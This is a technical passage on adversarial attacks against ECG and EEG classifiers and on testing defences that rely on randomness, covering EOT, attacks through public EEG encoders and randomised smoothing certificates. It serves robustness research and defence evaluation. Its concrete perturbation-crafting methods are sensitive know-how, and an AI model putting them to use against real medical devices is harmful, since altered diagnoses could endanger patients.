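Electrode positions also shift slightly between sessions, and the electrodes' contact with the skin changes. Whether this calls for EOT depends on where the attacker injects the perturbation. If the attacker edits a stored recording, the electrodes have already affected x and cannot change δ. A universal perturbation is the natural way to handle this variation between recordings. If the attacker injects the perturbation at the sensor, the changed contact would alter δ too, so EOT would be appropriate.

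Preprocessing applied after δ is added can transform δ differently in each session, because the recordings differ. Suppose the system divides each channel by its standard deviation, which is 10 microvolts in one session and 20 in the next. A change of 2 microvolts in the file then reaches the network as 0.2 in the first session and 0.1 in the second. An attacker with recordings from several earlier sessions could average over these scalings, or over the alignment matrices that mix the channels.

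A random filter is simpler, because the designer's code defines the distribution. The filter can't vary much without losing the brain signal. Suppose a motor-imagery system draws its lower cut-off between 6 and 10 Hz and its upper cut-off between 26 and 34 Hz. With ideal filters, everything from 10 to 26 Hz passes on every run. An attacker who keeps the perturbation inside that band avoids the randomness entirely, and EOT should find such a perturbation if the network is sensitive enough there.

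### What published EEG attacks average over

A universal perturbation is optimized for its average effect over a set of recordings. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) lists several such attacks on EEG classifiers, including one from 2025. If the training recordings come from many people and sessions, the perturbation may also remain effective despite some differences in electrode contact. The optimization does not favor robustness to a late start unless the attacker adds random delays to the objective.

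Zhang and colleagues' speller perturbations belong to the same group, since they were computed from training recordings and the same filter was used in every run. One perturbation failed when it started late, which is a good reason to try averaging over delays, but the failure doesn't show that a perturbation of the same size could work at every delay.

Cong and colleagues also list a 2024 attack by Meng and colleagues that uses *adversarial filtering*. The attacker passes the EEG through a harmful filter instead of adding a waveform. The attacker chooses this filter, whereas in a random defence the system draws the filter. Fitting one harmful filter to many trials averages over recordings. To average over transformations, the attacker would also have to draw random delays or filters from the system under attack.

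### Attacks through public encoders

Cong and colleagues studied an attacker who has neither the target model nor access to its outputs. Developers increasingly start from an EEG *foundation model*, a publicly released encoder trained on many kinds of recordings. They adapt it to their own task by training a small classifier on top of the unchanged encoder or by retraining the whole network. The resulting model may be private, but an attacker can still compute gradients through the public encoder.

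The encoder has no classes of its own, so the attacker needs a substitute for the classification loss. SW-ProxyCE builds one from a small set of labelled recordings, 20 per class in the main tests:

1. The attacker runs these recordings through the encoder and rescales the outputs, so that directions in which recordings of the same class vary widely don't dominate the comparison.
2. The average output for each class becomes its prototype.
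3. For the recording under attack, the attacker measures how similar its rescaled output is to each prototype. A cross-entropy loss turns these similarities into a gradient.
4. One step along the sign of that gradient, with ε = 0.1, gives the perturbation.

ε is in units of the channel's standard deviation because the preprocessing has already normalised the EEG. The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, on four-class motor imagery, where guessing would give 25%. Each test used a person whose recordings were not in the training data.

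| Encoder and private model | No attack | Random noise | SW-ProxyCE | SW-ProxyCE with labelled recordings from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM, small classifier | 48.0% | 47.6% | 23.6% | 33.1% |
| LaBraM, fully retrained | 52.3% | 52.0% | 37.0% | 43.8% |
| Neuro-GPT, small classifier | 41.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% | 20.9% |
| Neuro-GPT, fully retrained | 54.9% | 54.5% | 38.6% | 37.5% |
| CBraMod, small classifier | 45.4% | 45.3% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
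| CBraMod, fully retrained | 53.7% | 53.7% | 46.8% | 47.0% |

Across three tasks and these three encoders, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 32 points for models with a small classifier and 14 points for fully retrained ones. Retraining makes the private model differ more from the encoder the attacker can see, so the drop is smaller partly because the attack transfers less well. The smaller drop doesn't show that retrained models would resist a white-box attack.

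The last column uses labelled recordings from one person in a different dataset, made with different equipment. The average drop over the six models was 16.7 points, compared with 20.1 with 20 recordings per class from the same dataset, so the attacker didn't need recordings from the target's own electrodes. The comparison somewhat favours the outside recordings, because there were 74 of them per class, and more recordings generally made the attack stronger.

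SW-ProxyCE does not average over transformations or over the recordings under attack. It uses the labelled recordings to define the loss, but the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each trial and adds it only to that trial. The method's tolerance to different electrodes in the labelled set therefore does not show whether a finished perturbation would still work after a shift or a change of channel gain.

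Random preprocessing in the private model is also untested. Cong and colleagues add the perturbation after fixed filtering and normalisation, as do Zhang and Wu's framework and *RobustSeiz*. In the seizure task, for example, CBraMod receives EEG filtered to 4–32 Hz at 200 samples per second. The perturbation can contain frequencies up to 100 Hz, so 72% of its possible frequency range lies outside the filter's band. A random filter applied after the perturbation is added might remove a large part of it.

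An attacker who expected random filtering could average the SW-ProxyCE gradient over guessed filters before propagating it back to the EEG. The single-step version would need to sample several filters at once, because it has no later steps in which errors could cancel. Cong and colleagues also tried PGD and an attack with momentum, which reduced average balanced accuracy to 34.4% and 33.7%, compared with 37.5% for the single-step attack. The difference might be larger against a system with random preprocessing, as it was for image defences.

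If a random filter restored the private model's accuracy, the cause would be hard to identify. The filter might protect the model, or the perturbation might have transferred so weakly that any disturbance would disrupt it. Attacking the same model with full access and EOT would help distinguish these explanations.

### Which transformations carry over

Time shifts, gain changes, filtering and added noise occur in almost any sampled signal, and their gradients follow the same rules everywhere. An evaluator can reuse the code from a speech test, but not the settings:

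| Transformation | What depends on the signal |
|---|---|
| Time shift | The range, and whether the signal shifts too |
| Gain | The range, and whether later normalisation cancels the gain |
| Filtering | The frequencies that carry useful information |
| Additive noise | The level and frequency content of the noise |

The frequency band is the most obvious setting to change. Yakura and Sakuma's 1,000–4,000 Hz filter would remove an entire ECG recorded at 300 samples per second, which contains nothing above 150 Hz. The effect of random gain depends on what it multiplies. If it multiplies the whole altered recording and the next step divides by the standard deviation, the gain has no effect and averaging over it wastes computation. If it multiplies only the perturbation, because the contact at the injection point varies, normalisation doesn't cancel it.

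Room echo has no physical counterpart in heart or brain recordings, because a voltage measured at the skin doesn't reflect off walls. The two cases share only the mathematics of the random linear filter, so impulse responses recorded in concert halls and offices provide no information about the filters in an ECG device. Radio signals do reflect off surfaces, so the echo model has a physical counterpart in radio, although the delays and frequencies are very different.

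Moving an electrode changes the mixture of sources that each channel picks up, which has no equivalent in a single-microphone recording, so the transformation has to mix channels as well as rescale them. The same applies to electromyography, which records muscle activity through electrodes. The problem is simpler for a wearable motion sensor, because turning the device on the wrist rotates its three axes, and a random rotation describes that well. Photoplethysmography, which measures the pulse with light, often has only one or two channels, and changes in contact mainly affect the gain and the noise. For EEG, randomly changing each channel separately would be a poor model, because moving the cap shifts many electrodes together. Repeated sessions with the same person would give a more realistic distribution of these changes.

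## Testing biosignal defences that rely on randomness

Most published defences for ECG and EEG classifiers change the training and leave the finished classifier deterministic. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, Shao and Fu (2022) compared their ECG method with adversarial training, distillation and two kinds of regularisation, none of which adds randomness at test time. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2024) limited how much the last part of an ECG network can respond to a given change in its input. This limit is also a fixed property of the network.

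In *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) found no defence designed for EEG signals and tested five forms of adversarial training. The defences that Chen, Jia and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *PAT* were still mainly adversarial training.

A designer who wants to protect a biosignal classifier with randomness therefore has few direct results to rely on. The best-understood method is randomised smoothing, which comes from work on images and has a mathematical guarantee.

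### Randomised smoothing

A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P_{\eta \sim N(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\eta) = c\right].$$

Here f(x + η) is the label for one noisy copy and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Researchers first proposed this kind of voting without any guarantee, as *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) recounts. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved a tight one. If label A wins a share p_A of the votes, and p_A is more than half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

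$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the result. R is the *certified radius*. If A wins 97.7% of the votes, for example, R is 2σ.

To see why, compare the noisy copies of x with the noisy copies of x + δ. Both sets are Gaussian clouds with the same spread, and their centres are ‖δ‖₂ apart. If the clouds overlap heavily, the network can't treat them very differently, because most of the inputs it receives could have come from either one. In the worst case, the share of votes for A falls to

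$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R. The argument uses nothing about the network except p_A. It involves no gradient and no search for a perturbation, so a better attack can't overturn it.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator has to estimate it. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes a procedure that uses a first set of noisy runs to pick the leading label and a second set to calculate a lower confidence limit for that label's share of the votes. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. If all of 1,000 runs agree and the evaluator accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the lower limit p satisfies p¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, so p = 0.9931 and R = 2.46σ. With 100,000 unanimous runs, R is 3.81σ, so a hundred times as much computation extends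 the radius by only 55%.

### What the certificate doesn't cover

The certified radius limits the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation, while most ECG attack budgets limit the change in voltage at each sample. A perturbation of 10 microvolts at every one of 9,000 samples has an ℓ2 norm of 10 × √9,000, or 949 microvolts. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 50 microvolts, 1,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 123 microvolts, which is 1.3 microvolts per sample when spread evenly. To cover the full 10 microvolts per sample with the same votes, σ would have to be about 385 microvolts, which is larger than a typical P wave.

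Small changes in timing can also fall far outside the radius. By the earlier cosine formula, moving a 10 Hz wave by 10 milliseconds is equivalent to adding a perturbation 62% as large as the wave. The ordinary ℓ2 certificate gives no useful protection against such changes. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) adapts smoothing to a different distance, which measures how far parts of the signal have to move.

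The certificate applies to the signal at the point where the system adds the noise. Later steps are part of f, so the certificate covers them, but earlier steps may enlarge a perturbation. If a chain divides a channel by its standard deviation of 20 microvolts and then adds noise, a certified radius of 1 corresponds to about 20 microvolts in the recording. The conversion isn't exact because the perturbation also changes the standard deviation.

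A certified label can be wrong, because the proof shows only that the label stays the same within the certified radius. The proof also applies to a vote over unlimited runs, so a device that votes over ten runs can disagree with the certified classifier when p_A, the probability that a single run returns the certified label, is close to one half.

### Smoothing on ECGs and other time series

*CPR*, the ECG defence paper from December 2025, compares its own deterministic defence with a randomised smoothing baseline on PTB-XL, a large public set of 12-lead ECGs. The deterministic defence trains a network to separate the shape of the heartbeat from the background and classifies the heartbeat part. The attacks add smooth perturbations to the signal at the network input. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1.

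| Method | F1 without an attack | F1 under the smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing of the signal | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on smooth attacks | 0.795 | 0.712 |

The paper claims that its method, CPR, matches the "certified robustness" of randomised smoothing. Both methods score 0.632 under one attack, but CPR has no certificate, and the paper does not report the smoothed network's certified radius, noise level or number of votes. It also describes no attack that averages over the noise, so 0.632 is probably too high for randomised smoothing, and an EOT attack could lower that score below CPR's.

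CPR objects to smoothing mainly because it takes too long for real-time monitoring. Whether it does depends on the number of votes, which is not given. If one run takes 3.3 milliseconds, as in the earlier cost example, 1,000 runs take 3.3 seconds. That is acceptable for a 30-second recording on a server but may be too slow for a small battery-powered device.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, tested smoothing more thoroughly, although none of their six datasets contains ECG or EEG. They trained a network on series with Gaussian noise and random gaps. At test time they made 1,000 noisy copies of each series. Each copy's vote came from the network's scores averaged over five masks, each hiding about a tenth of the series. Only the noise is random at this stage. The masks stay the same for every input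 because the robustness guarantee requires the network to give identical results for identical inputs.

On measurements of chlorine in water, PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 changed the result for 98% of series without a defence, 55% with ordinary smoothing and 24% with smoothing and masks. With a budget of 1, the rates were 100%, 96% and 84%. The paper describes the attack as standard ℓ2 PGD and doesn't mention averaging over the noise or the masks. If the attack didn't average over either, the rates for the two defences understate how often an attacker could change the result.

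Their results also show why a certified radius means little without the accuracy, since a classifier that always gives the same answer has an unlimited radius. With ordinary smoothing on the same data, raising σ from 0.1 to 1.6 increased one network's average certified radius from 0.144 to 3.228 but reduced its accuracy from 82.1% to 54.8%. Two other kinds of network also ended up at 54% to 55%, perhaps because all three gave almost every series the same label.

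### Random filters, augmentation and purification

There is even less direct evidence on random filtering and random augmentation for biosignals, and the image results on such defences are discouraging. In a University of Texas at Arlington thesis, *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, Tiwari attacked an ECG classifier and an EEG seizure classifier in different frequency bands and found that perturbations between 0 and 5 Hz did the most damage to both. The thesis doesn't propose a random defence, but this result suggests how a random band-pass filter might fare. A filter whose lower edge varies between 0.5 and 1 Hz would leave most of the 0 to 5 Hz band open to the attacker, and a filter that removed the band would also remove part of the ECG.

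A classifier can be deterministic even if its design uses randomness. *ECG-ATK-GAN* (Hossain, Kamran and colleagues, 2021) uses random noise to generate extra training examples, but the component that labels heartbeats takes no random input, so an evaluator can attack it with plain PGD.

Diffusion purification, the method used in DiffPure, adds random noise to the input at test time and then cleans it. The published work on sampled signals is mostly about speech. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes how AudioPure adapted DiffPure's approach from images to audio. Another method, DAP, skips the added noise and cleans the attacked recording directly, which gives better sound but takes longer.

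A third method sets a separate noise level for each input. In an ECG version, the noise would therefore depend on the perturbation, which is the problem for EOT attacks described earlier. An ECG purifier could also harm patients without any attack. If its generative model was trained mostly on normal rhythms, it may make a rare abnormal beat look normal, so an evaluator should report accuracy for each diagnosis.

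Image purifiers did much worse once attacks used the full gradient, as described earlier, and *DiffAttack* (2023) names unstable gradients as one reason why standard attacks had failed on them. *ADS Guard*, which evaluates a purifier for building sensors, is a better example for biosignal tests to follow because its attack sends gradients through both the purifier and the classifier. That purifier is a fixed network, but a diffusion purifier for ECG would add randomness, so attacks on it would also need EOT.

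### Robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues argue that training a network on random preprocessing weakens the protection that the preprocessing provides. In the extreme case, the label of each input is the same for every draw of θ, so that F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for all x, and the attacker can ignore the preprocessing.

A classifier that takes a single number x as its input illustrates the trade-off. Half the inputs belong to class +1 and half to class −1, and each x is its class value plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The best classifier returns the sign of x. An attacker can move x by up to ε = 0.5 and always moves it that far towards the wrong class. Accuracy is Φ(1) = 0.841 without an attack and Φ(0.5) = 0.691 under attack, so the fraction of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack is 0.691/0.841 = 0.822.

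The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1 before taking the sign. This shifts every input upwards, so the classifier gets 92% of the +1 inputs right but only half of the −1 inputs. "Retraining" moves the threshold from 0 to 1 to correct for the shift. The last version takes a majority vote over an unlimited number of runs. The fourth column of the table gives Gao and colleagues' measure for these values.

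| Classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct inputs that stay correct, same draw | Correct inputs that stay correct, new draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Random preprocessing, not retrained | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.857 | 0.753 |
| Random preprocessing, retrained | 0.760 | 0.638 | 0.839 | 0.722 |
| Retrained, with unlimited voting | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 | 0.822 |

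By this measure, the random defence helps at first but loses part of its advantage after retraining and the rest with voting. Yet the random versions get fewer inputs right under attack than the undefended classifier. Their scores in the fourth column are higher only because the measure excludes inputs they misclassified before the attack, including many that would have been easy to attack.

The fourth column also uses the same random number before and after the attack. A real system would draw a new one, which removes the advantage, as the last column shows. Even without an attack, a new draw makes the retrained classifier misclassify 17% of the inputs it had just classified correctly.

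Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off in images. When they applied up to six of BaRT's random transformations to a network's inputs, retraining the network raised its accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With strong Gaussian noise, targeted attacks almost always failed on the original network but succeeded much more often after retraining.

Many biosignal networks already train on augmented data. Chen and colleagues, for example, train PAT's EEG classifier on extra copies of each recording that are 5% larger or smaller. Leaving that random scaling on at test time would probably add little protection, because training has made the network insensitive to it. A designer can get a first indication of whether randomness will help by running clean recordings many times and counting how often the label changes. If it rarely changes, the randomness is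 unlikely to protect much against an attack, although a network could still respond differently to the random draws when the input contains a perturbation.

The one-dimensional model doesn't show how much protection remains in a real network. It has only one direction to attack, so the attacker never has to estimate a gradient. Its undefended classifier is already the best possible one, so noise can't improve it. In any number of dimensions, voting over symmetric noise leaves a straight decision boundary where it was, but it can smooth a jagged one. Training with noise can also move the boundary further from the data. An ECG network with voting may therefore be more robust than the original, and some of that gain can be proved with randomised smoothing.

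In their plain-language summary *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues say they found no evidence that random preprocessing works against a white-box attacker, though it can hinder one who has only a few queries. They suggest using randomness to choose between independent ways of solving the task. An ECG system could pick one of several frequency bands at random, if each band contained enough information for the diagnosis. An attacker would then have to spread the attack budget over all the bands. Wiedeman and Wang similarly divided the frequencies between the networks in their ECG ensemble, but not at random.

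### A test for a random ECG classifier

Suppose that a classifier takes 30-second, single-lead ECGs sampled at 300 Hz. On each run, it applies a band-pass filter with a random lower edge between 0.5 and 1 Hz and a random upper edge between 30 and 40 Hz. It then shifts the signal by a random amount of up to half a second and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 microvolts. The label is the majority vote over 25 runs. An evaluator could test this classifier as follows.

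The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the stored recording, before the random filter, with ℓ∞ budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 microvolts. The evaluator should report robust accuracy separately at each budget. Some ECG papers, including one by Chen, Si and colleagues, combine results from several budgets into one score, which can hide a collapse in accuracy at one of them.

**Attack through every step.** For draw i, write H_i for the filter, S_i for the shift and g_i for the gradient at the network input. The attack then uses

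$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H_i^{\top} S_i^{\top} g_i.$$

Every step has an exact gradient, so the attack needs no BPDA. To check the code, the evaluator can fix the random numbers, change δ slightly and compare the change in the loss with the change that the gradient predicts. Since the system decides by a vote over several runs, the evaluator should also try a loss that levels off once a run gives the wrong class.

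Any perturbation between 1 and 30 Hz passes all the filters, so the random band edges will probably not hinder the attacker much. The shift moves the recording and the perturbation together, so they stay aligned, but it may change how the network samples both.

The evaluator should choose m by the earlier rule, which includes a comparison with one draw per step at the same total number of gradients. The evaluator should also run the same attack on a copy of the system with a fixed filter, no shift and no noise, to find out how robust the network is without the randomness.

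**An attack without gradients can help reveal faulty gradients.** HopSkipJump, for example, uses only the labels that the classifier returns. It has less information than PGD, so if it does better at the same budget, that suggests PGD's gradients are faulty. The budgets have to match for this comparison to work. Hossain and colleagues' ECG classifier was 98.4% accurate under PGD and 71.9% under HopSkipJump, but a larger perturbation may explain the difference. PGD had a budget of 0.01 on signals scaled from 0 to 1, while the signals from HopSkipJump were visibly noisy.

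This check is slow on a random system. If the attack needs 10,000 labels and each label takes 25 runs of 3.3 milliseconds, one recording takes about 14 minutes. A sample of 50 recordings is enough for a check and would take about 12 hours.

After the attack, the evaluator keeps the perturbation δ fixed, draws new filters, shifts and noise, and takes the 25-run vote that the deployed classifier uses. Repeating this 20 times shows how often each recording gets a wrong label. The evaluator should do the same for the clean recordings and report accuracy over the whole test set, because a score that covers only the correctly classified recordings can favour a defence that misclassifies more clean recordings.

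The evaluator should calculate confidence intervals by patient, because several recordings from one person are likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose that 1,000 recordings come from 100 patients, ten each, and that results within a patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as for independent recordings. At 50% accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±7.3 percentage points, while treating the recordings as independent would give ±3.1. The evaluator can get the correct interval by repeatedly resampling whole patients with all their recordings. When comparing the random system with its fixed copy, the evaluator should use the same resampled patients for both.

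### Reading the results

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack is the same with and without the randomness | The network's training or the fixed part of the filter provides any robustness |
| An attack that ignores the randomness fails, but EOT succeeds | The defence works only against an attacker who doesn't account for it |
| One draw per step works as well as 30 at equal cost | The attack can average across steps, which says nothing about how robust the system is |
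| Accuracy is still falling as the evaluator adds draws or steps | The current figure is too high, and the search has to continue |
| The attack without gradients does better than PGD | The gradients or the loss are faulty, and the evaluator should discard the PGD result |
| Accuracy barely falls even with a very large budget | The attack is broken, since a large enough perturbation can replace the whole ECG |
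| Every attack levels off, and the random system stays ahead of its fixed copy by more than the confidence interval | The randomness probably helps at this budget and injection point |

Accuracy that rises under attack is another warning sign. Chowdhury and Hossain report 88.21% accuracy for their EEG network on clean data, but 100.00%, 99.99% and 99.94% under single-step attacks with budgets of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. One of the established networks in the comparison rose from 47.66% to 99.44%. They attribute the high scores to the use of spectrograms and an ensemble, but neither feature explains why an attack would make the networks more accurate. The figures under attack may come from networks trained on attacked examples. Such a network can learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation, because a single-step attack normally uses the label to compute the perturbation.

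For the ECG system above, the evaluator could also calculate a certificate, because the last random step adds Gaussian noise. Neither a time shift nor an ideal band-pass filter can increase the perturbation's energy, so the certified radius also holds for a perturbation in the stored recording. The certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy and the strongest attack gives an upper limit, as long as both use the same norm and the system takes enough votes.

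With this little noise, however, the two limits would be far apart. With σ = 20 microvolts, 1,000 unanimous votes certify an ℓ2 radius of 49 microvolts, or about 0.5 microvolts per sample for an evenly spread perturbation. The smallest budget in the test allows 20 times as much per sample. Beyond the certified radius, the certificate guarantees nothing, so any claim of robustness depends on how thoroughly the evaluator has searched for an attack.
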